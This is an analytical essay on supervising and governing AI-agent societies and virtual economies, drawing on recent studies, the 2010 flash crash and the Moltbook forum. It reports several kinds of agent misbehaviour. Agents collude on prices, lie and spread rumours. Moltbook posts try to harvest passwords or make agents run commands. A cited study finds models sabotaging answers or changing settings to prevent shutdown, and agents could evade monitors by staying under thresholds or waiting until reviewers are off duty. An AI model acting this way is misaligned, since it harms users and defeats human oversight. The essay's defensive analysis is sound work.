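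Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the regulator around the same condition as in the intimidation example, that the chance of punishment times the loss it causes must be at least the gain. One advantage over the town's police was that a program checked the market directly, so the regulator did not depend on reports. Another was that its fines reduced the profit the agents were instructed to maximise, whereas Anchor's fine took away something it had not been instructed to pursue.

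The threat of punishment alone was not enough. The regulator had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it imposed 427 fines.

The success may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers measured collusion with the same kind of statistics that triggered the fines. Agents clearly did less of what the regulator was measuring, but they may have found other ways to avoid competing. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that fall, which makes it weaker evidence of competition. The researchers warn that agents could learn to stay just under fixed thresholds.

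### Contracts and mediators

An operator can also change the incentives so that agents don't gain by cheating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with six models and four simple games. The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent therefore earns 1 point more by cheating, whatever the other does.

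A contract can reverse this. Suppose both agents sign an agreement that an agent that cheats a cooperating partner must pay that partner 2 points. The cheater then ends up with 1 point and its partner with 2. Cooperating now earns 1 point more than cheating, whatever the other agent does.

A mediator achieves the same result without payments. Each agent can let the mediator choose its move, and the mediator announces its plan in advance. For example, it will cooperate if both agents delegate to it, and cheat on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If both delegate, they get 2 points each. An agent that refuses while its partner delegates gets at most 1, because the mediator cheats on the partner's behalf. Delegating is therefore never worse than cheating directly.

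Each agent proposed a contract or mediator, the agents voted, and a program enforced the winning proposal. In the table, 0% means the agents did as badly as if they had all cheated, and 100% means they did as well as if they had all cooperated.

| Arrangement | Gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with a detailed record that includes their past partners' behaviour | 23% |
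| New partners, with a record of their own behaviour only | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that gradually switched to the more successful models, both mediators and contracts came very close to 100%.

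The results for reputation were weak. The agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Publishing everyone's record may therefore do little to make agents behave in virtual towns, where they meet many different neighbours.

### A market with sixteen cheats

Contracts did much worse in a longer experiment that looked more like a town. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) put 18 agents in a market with three goods. Each agent could make one good, losing 1 point for every unit it made and gaining 3 points for every unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each other good came out 4 points ahead. But an agent could also cheat by accepting a trade, taking the goods and delivering nothing. The market ran for 200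 rounds, and from round 51 the researchers added programs that always cheated, until there were 16.

| Arrangement | Average points per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and find new ones | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty | 1,130 |
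| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that charges a fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish each other | 685 |

If both agents sent a trade to the mediator, neither could keep the other's goods without handing over its own. The mediator was free and took one step to use. A contract took several steps, and many agents didn't want to risk the penalty. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, 3,330 reached the delivery date, and agents broke 21.3% of those. Contracts may have done better in CoopEval because its agents had to agree on only one contract for a short game.

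Ng and Shen say punishment did poorly because each agent left it to others, and the court did poorly because it charged fees and fined agents for failed complaints. This can't be the whole explanation. If agents had ignored the court and the punishments, they should have done about as well as agents with messages only. But the punishment and court groups were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any of the added cheats arrived. Agents may have wasted points on punishing each other, or the gap may partly be chance, because each arrangement was run only once.

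The mediator also survived deliberate attacks. In the most damaging one, the attacking AI agents mentioned a real trade and added a claim that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest agents traded less with each other and earned 13.3% less overall, but the market kept going. An earlier, clumsier attack had somehow raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, so the exact size of either effect is doubtful. Still, the attack fits the limits of gates described earlier, since the mediator could guarantee a trade but couldn't stop a rumour from putting agents off trading.

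Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues agree. The more successful arrangements in all these experiments used a program to enforce the rules and didn't require honest agents to pay a fee, walk to a police station or risk revenge.

Nobody has yet tested these arrangements together in one persistent world, though an operator would probably want to combine them by blocking theft, offering a mediator for trades and fining any remaining violations. Ng and Shen used one model and tested each arrangement separately. Grok's response to punishment may not be typical of other models.

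Effective contracts can also harm people outside them. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents can be collusion against everyone else. For example, two potion sellers could sign a contract that penalises whichever of them cuts its price first, and an engine that enforced every contract would enforce this price-fixing too. The operator therefore has to decide which agreements to enforce.

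### When the operator cheats

Gates, fines and mediators all depend on an engine that isn't rigged. Trusting the engine may be reasonable in a game with one operator, but it is less so when several companies send agents to a marketplace that one of them runs.

When Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town among three organisations, the dishonest host let one of its own agents, Anchor, commit 71 crimes and deleted them from the log. The host upheld all 55 of its own false reports and rejected all 42 of the agents' complaints, including 15 from its own side, because Anchor attacked its colleagues too.

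The same tricks failed when the organisations shared a record. Each kept its own copy of the signed actions and checked new ones against the agreed rules. An organisation's action took effect only if all the others accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's found the crime in the record. The two honest organisations blocked all 79 crimes the cheating one tried to push through, and all 55 false reports failed.

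The researchers treated these results as checks on the set-up, and learned more from how the agents reacted. They had expected agents under the dishonest host to stop filing useless complaints or to retaliate. Instead, agents from the honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents. Companies that send agents to someone else's platform can't count on those agents to protect themselves from a dishonest host.

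A shared record also has limits. Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson (2026) explain in *CoordX Types* that each rule can look only at an action and what came before it, so that every party reaches the same answer. Suppose Flora has ten credits and signs two payments at the same moment, one giving all ten to Anchor and the other all ten to Mira. Each payment is valid on its own. The record accepts both and marks the credits as spent twice, but somebody still has to decide who gets the money. Signatures prove who wrote each message, but a signed message can still be false.

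The voting rule in the study also gives every organisation a veto, which lets an honest member block a crime but could also let a dishonest one block a rival's honest trades. The cheating organisation never tried this. The researchers also didn't test two organisations lying together, which under their rule could apparently convict an innocent agent of the third. The copies of the record only determined which actions were allowed. A single engine still carried them out, and the study assumed that whoever ran it would respect the decision. If another organisation controls the engine, the shared record lets an organisation that trusts nobody else prove that it was cheated, but may not prevent the cheating.

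## Can trouble in the virtual world be kept out of the real one?

A runtime gate works only inside the world engine. It can stop Flora from taking Anchor's credits, but once someone has exchanged credits for dollars or an agent has emailed a stranger, the engine can't reverse either. The operator therefore also has to decide what may pass between the virtual world and the real one.

*Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with each other. It classifies these economies by whether people designed them or they arose unplanned, and by their permeability, which is how closely they are connected to the outside economy. In a permeable economy, a crash inside can hurt people outside, and a rise in the price of computing outside can upset the market inside. The table gives an example of each combination.

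| | Little crosses the boundary | A lot crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| People designed it | Rehm's fishery, where agents catch imaginary fish | Project Deal, where agents sold employees' own possessions |
| It arose unplanned | Agents in a closed game start using a spare item as money | Booking and shopping agents from many companies start dealing with each other online |

The closed game is hypothetical. Project Sid's gems come closest, but Altera handed some of them out. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an unplanned economy could stay partly separate if people and agents found it hard to pay each other. But they expect the online case, and note that a fully open, unplanned agent economy would just be agents taking part in the ordinary economy.

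### A currency of their own

Money is the most direct way for trouble in a virtual world to reach the real one. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents could trade in a separate currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money or computing time only under supervision. Agents could then make thousands of fast trades without each trade changing the balance of a bank account.

Suppose 100 credits are worth $1, and a bug lets one agent create 10 million credits, nominally worth $100,000. If the exchange pays out at most L credits a day and the operator takes T days to notice the bug, the loss in dollars is at most

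L × T / 100

With a limit of 50,000 credits a day and two days' delay, that is $1,000. The limit works even though nobody has found the bug. But it must apply to all accounts together, because otherwise the agent could spread its credits over 200 accounts and withdraw everything in a day.

The limit also delays honest users. Someone with 500,000 credits would need at least ten days to withdraw them, and longer if others were withdrawing too. Ginko's depositors faced similar delays.

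Some community currencies, which local groups issue for use among themselves, go further and forbid or tightly limit exchange for other currencies. Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in having several such currencies, because the failure of one is less likely to spread. But users have less reason to take part if they can't spend their agents' earnings elsewhere.

A ban on exchange can also miss sales for outside money, like the Ebank executive's in *EVE Online*, because an engine can't distinguish them from gifts. Human approval of every exchange would help only if the reviewers kept paying attention, and people's attention tends to lapse over a long run of approval requests.

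A more basic objection is that a separate currency protects people's bank balances but not the services they rely on. If a delivery company's agents buy their computing time with credits, a collapse in the currency could stop its vans even if no dollars left the virtual world. Tomašev and colleagues accept that insulation depends partly on how much of all economic activity passes through the agent economy. A separate currency might therefore offer much less protection when the virtual world is a large marketplace than when it is a small game.

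### Equal budgets at an auction

Whoever issues a new currency can decide how much of it everyone starts with. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount and letting their agents bid for scarce resources, such as computing power, data or a place at the front of a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under his *envy test*, a division is fair if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. Here, a share is whatever the agent bought plus the currency it has left.

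Suppose Anna and Ben each have 100 credits and need a hotel room for the same weekend. The beach room is worth 50 credits more to Anna than the station room, while the station room is worth 25 credits more to Ben than the beach room. Anna's agent buys the beach room for 60, leaving 40, and Ben's agent buys the station room for 30, leaving 70. Neither wants to swap both room and remaining credits with the other. Anna would gain 30 credits but lose a room worth 50 more to her, and Ben would lose 30 credits and the room he prefers.

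Now suppose Ben's agent bids badly and pays 90 for the station room, leaving him 10 credits. If he swapped with Anna, he would gain 30 credits and lose only 25 in the value of the room. He therefore envies her share, even though their budgets were equal, because their agents were not equally good at bidding.

Tomašev and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and the price gap between strong and weak models in Project Deal makes it serious. They also point out that the auction leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one.

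Fake identities are another problem, because if every account receives 100 credits, a person who opens ten has 1,000 to spend. The proposed defence is *proof of personhood*, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. One system scans the person's iris, and another relies on connections to people it has already verified. Both tie a virtual account to a real person, so a rule meant to keep the auction fair slightly weakens the separation between the virtual world and the real one. People who refuse the scan may lose their credits.

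The exchange can also undo the scheme, because the budgets stop being equal once Anna buys another 1,000 credits with dollars. An operator who wants equal budgets therefore has to stop people from buying credits, and accept the loss of income if credit sales fund the world.

### What crosses without money

Closing the exchange leaves at least four other channels open. The AI Village's agents annoyed hundreds of strangers using only *internet access*. An operator can restrict agents to saved copies of web pages or a list of approved sites, and block outgoing messages, but the agents then lose current prices, replies and outside customers. Even reading carries some risk because of what Tomašev and colleagues call agent traps, such as websites built to make a visiting agent reveal private information or spend its owner's money. Several times in 2026, agents in test environments affected outside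 systems, so an operator should test the boundary before relying on it.

*Human participants* can carry almost anything between the virtual world and the real one, including passwords, rumours and payments made elsewhere. Letting people watch but not take part reduces this, but it would leave SpaceMolt's coaches with nothing to do and a marketplace with no customers. Spectators could also still act on what they read.

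Trouble can spread through *shared computing* when the agents use the same machines or paid account as other services. When Anthropic's agents jammed their queue, anyone else who needed it would have had to wait too. Separate machines or a fixed quota prevent this, but leave capacity idle when the agents aren't using it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tying an agent currency to a community's shared computing power. This could help divide the computing fairly, but a crash in the currency would then also affect who can use the machines.

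The last channel is *memory*. An agent might spend its morning in a virtual town and its afternoon on a company's accounts, and bring along a trick it learned from a neighbour. In Vaid's experiments, a predecessor's notes were enough to make many fresh agents continue its cheating. The strictest rule is never to use an agent from the town for anything else, but that would defeat the purpose of a world built to train agents for use elsewhere. A less strict rule is to let agents keep only notes that somebody has checked, though gates are bad at checking meaning.

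### Is a sealed world useless?

Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because agents must eventually deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. This is true of an economy built to book holidays, but doubtful for one built for research. Rehm's fishery had no real customers, yet it showed that the layout of a ballot can change which laws agents pass.

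*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes a more ambitious use of such worlds. A government could introduce a tax reform into a simulated economy and watch how households, companies and banks respond over time, before trying it on real people. A regulator could test how investors who use borrowed money behave under different borrowing limits. Neither test requires trade with the outside world. Their value depends on whether the simulated households behave like real ones.

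If permeability covers any influence on the outside, such as a finding that changes a minister's mind, the original claim is almost true by definition, since nobody can learn from a world that affects nothing. A research world then isn't really sealed, but that gives no reason to let money or messages out. Tomašev and colleagues can't mean that sealed worlds have no use at all, because they also expect that high-risk industries may have to test agents in one first.

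An operator can stop agents from moving real money or acting outside the virtual world and still let people read the results. A wrong result could do harm if a government copied a tax that worked only on simulated households. But people would have time to question the result before adopting the tax, while an agent could send a payment without anyone checking it first.

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that no single actor controls permeability, because it results from the choices of many people. This is persuasive for the economy as a whole. Suppose ten marketplaces would all be safer if none of them let agents pay from bank accounts. The first to allow it may win customers from the other nine, so each has a reason to allow it even if all of them would prefer that none did. Preventing this takes an agreement among the marketplaces or a law.

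The argument is weaker for a single virtual world. Its operator decides whether the engine includes an email tool or a currency exchange, but doesn't control whether outsiders sell accounts to each other or bet on the town's elections.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised pilots that have a specific task, such as managing a university campus's energy, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. These pilots are connected to the real world, and their small size is meant to limit any damage.

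### The flash crash of 2010

Size is a weaker protection when losses can spread between markets in minutes. This happened on 6 May 2010, with programs much simpler than language models. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report on how it began. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started an automatic program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

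Volume was a poor guide to demand. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them with each other. In about 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A program following the 9% rule would respond to 27,000 such trades by selling another 2,430 contracts, although no new buyer had appeared.

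The fall reached the stock market because other traders bought the cheap futures and sold matching shares and funds. The Dow Jones index of leading companies dropped 9% in about ten minutes, according to TD Ameritrade (2020). By 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment the futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then reopened with an auction, and the price steadied and began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

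The pause did not help individual shares, where buyers were still pulling out. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The rule for halting the whole stock market then required a 10% fall in the Dow, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so a 9% fall didn't trigger it. The first threshold is now a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which normally stops trading for 15 minutes. Each share also has its own price band, based on its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

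Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders had not changed how they responded to prices. These traders and the slower middlemen together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Someone who tested each trading program earlier that week might have found nothing wrong.

An operator can build similar halts into a virtual market, but their length has to suit the agents. A five-second halt would last only half a turn in SpaceMolt. A halt should also stop conversion between virtual and outside money, or agents that can't sell inside the world may rush to withdraw. If many agents are copies of one model, they may all place the same order again when trading resumes.

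A halt works best against a temporary shortage of buyers. The shares were still valuable in 2010, so their prices recovered once people had time to assess them. Ginko also suspended withdrawals, but a pause couldn't provide money the bank didn't have.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They seemed to be founding a religion called Crustafarianism, writing manifestos against humanity and inventing a private language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

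The forum was much less separate from people than it looked. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped an owner from registering more with a simple script. The owners also wrote the files that set each agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules.

Schlicht had said AI wrote all of the site's code. Within minutes of looking, Wiz found a key on the public website that gave anyone full access to the database. A stranger could post as any agent or rewrite existing posts, which other agents would then read. Private messages between agents contained access keys for unrelated services, including OpenAI accounts, so a fault in the forum could have cost its users money elsewhere. Wiz reported the problem on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability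 about three hours later.

People had already exploited such flaws. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, humans staged the post in which an agent appeared to call for a secret language. A cryptocurrency linked to the excitement rose by 1,800%, as Li notes, so anyone who held it could profit from a post that made the agents seem conscious. That gave some people a financial motive, but it doesn't prove who wrote any particular post.

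Li tried to separate agents from people by timing. Moltbook's agents normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at regular intervals. Li measured this with

CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average time between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those times. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

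Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. There was also plain manipulation, with four accounts writing 32% of all comments until the platform intervened and their share fell to 0.5%.

The percentages are rough because timing is an indirect clue. An agent on a laptop that its owner often closes would post irregularly even if nobody prompted it, and a person can schedule posts to appear every four hours. As a check, Li looks at the 44-hour shutdown after the security breach. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. But every owner had to log their agents back in by hand, so the early accounts may just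 have had attentive owners, who didn't necessarily write the posts.

Who wrote the posts may not matter much for safety. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 228,684 posts from the first weeks and judged 18.28% to be harmful. Most of these were manipulative or abusive, though the researchers concede that their "manipulative" category may be too broad. The roughly 3,400 plainly malicious posts (1.48% of the total) are more worrying. Some tried to collect passwords, and others urged agents to install untrusted add-ons or run commands on their host computers.

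Many of the agents could have obeyed, because their software gave them access to their owners' files and let them run commands. A post on a forum for agents could therefore lead to damage on somebody's home computer. 10a Labs counted the posts agents could have encountered but didn't measure how often agents followed the instructions in them.

Moltbook is still running and has grown. In February it added a test meant to keep humans from posting, but 10a Labs reports that people can get past it by hand or with a language model. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought the site in March. According to Firstpost, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had said he was more interested in how easily people got in than in the agents' humanlike talk. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents and found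 patterns of activity and popularity much like those in human communities. These patterns don't show whether the agents are acting on their own, because people have influenced so many of the accounts.

Meta seems to have wanted Moltbook's link between agents and their owners more than its society of agents. An internal message quoted in TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* describes a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry can't show whether an agent or its owner wrote a post, but it would give someone harmed by an agent a person to hold responsible.

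## How can people supervise a world that runs faster than they can follow?

Tracing an agent to its owner helps only after somebody has noticed the harm. Suppose a world has 1,000 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, for a total of 1.44 million actions a day. Reading a day's actions at ten seconds each would take 4,000 hours, so the operator would need 500 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the agents acted as often as SpaceMolt allows, the operator would need 3,000 reviewers. Ten seconds is also too short for many checks, such as finding out whether an agent that begs for credits is really poor.

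*Virtual Agent Economies* concludes that real-time human oversight will often be impossible, so guardrails have to be in place beforehand. But runtime gates can't judge what an action means, so a person or another system still has to review what the agents do.

### What a sample can catch

Reading a random sample is much cheaper. If reviewers check each action with probability p, the chance that they see at least one of n harmful actions is

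1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Five people can check 1% of actions, which is 14,400 a day and takes 40 hours of work in total. They have a 1% chance of seeing a single harmful action, such as one theft. If there are 69 related harmful actions, such as thefts by the same gang, they have a 50% chance of seeing at least one, and with 299 the chance rises to 95%.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they check. In the study of Claude Code's permission prompts, testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, it would take about 510 harmful actions, instead of 69, to have an even chance of catching at least one.

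Random sampling is unsuitable for catching actions that can each do irreversible damage. A 1% sample misses a payment that empties someone's savings 99 times out of 100. The operator should have a person check every irreversible action before it takes effect. In a world with 1.44 million actions a day, if one in a thousand is irreversible, that is 1,440 checks a day, or four hours' work at ten seconds each.

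Reviewing actions one at a time also fails when no single action is harmful. Anthropic's pricing agents matched each other's prices to the penny through public listings, and a reviewer who saw one listing would have seen an ordinary price.

The operator's choice of what to sample also matters. In the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt, one of the ten residents, Anchor, committed about nine-tenths of the crimes in two of the studies. A reviewer who picked one resident at random and read everything it did would usually have missed Anchor, while a reviewer who sampled actions from the whole town would soon have found it. An agent that notices that reviewers work only during office hours can also wait until evening to break the rules.

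### An automated judge that accused witnesses

A language model can read a world's entire log. In Emergence World, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified all 70,489 logged actions in the five towns, in batches of 50. Akkil and colleagues then checked every message it flagged as deception against the credit ledger, the votes and the action log.

| Town | Confirmed lies | False alarms | Impossible to check | All deception flags |
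|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The other 11 flags in the Claude town came from the residents' declared experiments with false claims. In the mixed town, only 12 of 28 flags were correct. Four of the false alarms were offers to pay for votes, which may be corrupt but contained no lie.

Other false alarms are more worrying, because the judge flagged agents for truthfully reporting a crime. One agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. According to the logs, Anvil had done both, but the judge labeled the complaint fabricated. If the engine had automatically punished agents whenever the judge flagged them, it would have punished witnesses in a world where reporting a crime is already dangerous.

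At the same rate of flags per action, the world with 1,000 agents would produce about 1,650 flags a day. If a person needs five minutes to check each one against the records, the checking would take 17 people instead of 500. About 290 of the flags would be false, and another 350 would concern claims that no record could settle.

Nobody knows how many lies the judge missed. Akkil and colleagues checked for missed cases only among punches, thefts and fires, which agents commit with dedicated tools, and the judge caught all of those. Lies are harder to catch, and the judge was given at most 300 characters of an action's details and nothing outside the batch of 50, so it could easily miss a misleading omission. When a request to the model failed, the software recorded the whole batch as innocent. The judge also came from the same model family as the agents in the Gemini town, which may have made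 it more lenient there.

To estimate how many lies the judge missed, people have to check a random sample of the actions it did not flag. If they read 299 and find no lies, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged actions are lies. In a world with 1.44 million actions a day, there could still be more than 14,000 missed lies a day.

### Totals, alarms and agents that watch each other

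An operator can also measure the society as a whole. This can reveal price-fixing that no single listing would show, though not who is responsible. It also depends on choosing the right measures. Akkil and colleagues scored each town on eleven measures, including crime, public writing and the circulation of money. The mixed town's residents used the widest range of tools, published the most posts (360) and circulated credits more than five times as fast as residents of the Claude town. Seven of the mixed town's ten residents died, but an operator who watched only those figures would have thought it the liveliest of the five towns.

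Measures are more useful when they trigger a response. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose alarms with several levels in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). If transactions suddenly speed up, for example, the engine could first charge more for each one or slow down the agents responsible. If the trouble spreads, the engine could pause all non-essential activity until someone finds the cause. Unlike the market halts described earlier, such an alarm could also respond to one group hoarding resources or to a sudden rise in the number of new tools.

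Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed limit. If 1,000 transfers an hour set off an alarm, an agent can make 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest hidden limits that change over time. But a secret limit can't deter anyone, and it makes a dishonest operator harder to catch. A compromise is to publish the rule against flooding the market and keep only the exact limit secret.

An alarm that only messages the operator is also of little use if the operator is asleep. When residents of the rebuilt town ran low on energy, an automatic recharge could save them without waiting for the operator.

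Agents can watch each other at any hour, but copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, and victims often don't report harm. A supervising agent may also side with the agent it is supposed to supervise. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect itself or another model, for example by deliberately adding errors to its answers or changing settings to prevent a shutdown. Newer models may behave differently, but an operator should test its supervising agents on cases where the right answer is to shut another agent down.

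### Four layers of defence

Since every method of supervision has gaps, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose using many at once. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that it may first appear in a network of specialised agents that pass work to each other, where tests of individual agents would miss it.

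Their first layer is the design of the market, which includes controlled connections to the outside, small taxes on transactions, and deposits that agents lose if they cause harm. The second is a set of minimum standards for each agent, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to stop it. The third is monitoring by software and by trained people with the authority to intervene. The fourth is outside the market and includes liability law, insurance and international agreements.

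The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses a tenth of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all of them. If they all miss the same tenth, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

The proposal may be weak here because it uses AI to judge whether agents have fulfilled contracts, to decide when an agent loses its deposit and to watch the market. If all of these ran on similar models, one misleading message could fool them all. Tomašev and colleagues say that AI judges need protection from manipulation and should come from independent bodies. They also warn that capable agents might overwhelm human reviewers with requests, and that whoever controls the central machinery could turn it against everyone else. They did not test the layers, alone or together, so the paper suggests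 safeguards to try but does not show that they work.

### Does the first week reveal the outcome?

These worlds would be much easier to supervise if problems always appeared early. Akkil and colleagues say that each town's fate was "essentially fixed" within the first week, and that forecasting the outcome looks feasible.

This is true but unhelpful for two of the five towns, because everyone in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns had died by then. In the Claude town, the judge flagged nothing until the tenth day, so the first week gave no sign of the lying that later set the town apart. In the mixed town, the judge had flagged 127 actions of all kinds after seven days. At that pace, the total would have been about 310 by the end of the log, but it was 600. In the Gemini town, the first week's pace would have led to about 600 flags, but the final count was 1,018. These raw counts include false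 alarms. They suggest that the first week's flags put the three surviving towns in the right order but greatly understated how much trouble was coming in two of them.

Akkil and colleagues also chose each town's label, such as "collapse" or "stable deliberative governance", after seeing how it turned out. A proper test would define the outcome beforehand, for example as fewer than five residents alive on day 15. The forecaster would see only the first few days of new runs that weren't used to develop the method. The forecaster would also have to do better than someone who knew only which model the residents used, since a forecast like "Grok towns die" might be accurate without a week of data.

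The test would need many runs, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues recorded between 2 and 123 crimes under identical rules. A forecaster who is right only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of being right about five towns out of five. Being right about 20 out of 20 would be good evidence that a forecaster is at least 86% accurate. The researchers should also count false alarms and record whether each warning came early enough for somebody to act.

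Related research gives mixed support. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) replaced expensive agents with simple statistical models to forecast how opinions would change. Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings based on public data. It also improved the pooled forecast for groups on new questions, but that gain depended on how the conditions changed. So a good model of each resident doesn't guarantee a good forecast for the town. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that signs of uncertainty during long research tasks were of limited use for predicting whether a single agent would fail, partly because agents switched to a different path before the end.

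### Stopping and restoring a world

When an alarm goes off, the operator may have to pause the world, find out what happened and restore an earlier state. The pause has to stop the clock as well as the agents. In the rebuilt town, an agent's energy ran out in six game hours and the agent died after ten more at zero, so if the clock kept running, a pause could kill every agent within 16 game hours. The operator also has to stop any work that agents have delegated to others.

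A saved state has to contain more than balances and positions. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for testing agents, restores the market's database, the agents' working files and the exact text that each model had in view, which can't be reconstructed from logs and files alone. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that many existing tools save either the files or the memory of running programs, without coordinating the two. If the parts are saved at different moments, Flora may remember paying Anchor when the ledger shows no payment.

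The operator has to check a restored world before letting it run. *SecondChance* (2026) describes checking tool outputs, database values and hashes, which are short codes that change if the data changes. Even a perfect restoration doesn't guarantee that events will happen the same way again, because the agents may make different choices and outside information may have changed.

Restoring a world to an earlier state can't undo actions already taken outside it, and may repeat them. Suppose an agent sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores it to the moment before the payment, so the agent doesn't remember paying and pays again. A bank can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the agent writes a new request with a new number, and Bob gets $1,000. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restoration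 made the payment twice, and none of the ten without one did. None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in the paper could guarantee that an outside action happens exactly once.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back permissions it has already used. If a manager approves one deletion and the agent carries it out, restoring the agent to the moment after the approval may make the permission appear unused. A system can prevent this by keeping the record of outside actions and used permissions separate from the saved state, and checking it before every outside action. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a design that keeps these records through a restoration and never revives a withdrawn permission. Few systems go this far. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works, and only 27 included any way to return to an earlier state.

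Banks can reverse some fraudulent payments, but the operator then depends on the bank, and nobody can take back an email once a stranger has read it. It is safer to hold outgoing payments and messages for a while, perhaps an hour, so that the operator can still cancel them, although this would also delay honest users.

Restoring an earlier state also destroys honest work. In the world with 1,000 agents, going back six hours erases 360,000 actions. Reversing only the harmful ones is difficult once other agents have built on them. If Flora steals ten credits and spends them at Mira's shop, taking them back from Mira punishes an innocent seller. The operator could instead create ten new credits for the victim, which adds slightly to the money supply but leaves everyone else's trades alone.

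### Votes that should wait for a person

Some of the hardest actions to reverse in a self-governing world are the residents' collective decisions. In Emergence World, for example, residents could vote to delete a resident or to add a tool that residents had written. A new tool deserves special care because it may allow actions that the existing gates don't cover.

A person should have to approve any vote that creates an agent, adds a tool or opens a connection to the outside before it takes effect. The same goes for votes that change who may vote or weaken the operator's power to stop the world. If nobody answers, the change shouldn't happen. Votes on taxes, meetings and most laws can take effect at once, provided the operator can reverse them. Votes to delete a resident can too, if the operator saves the resident's memory and settings so that the deletion is only a suspension.

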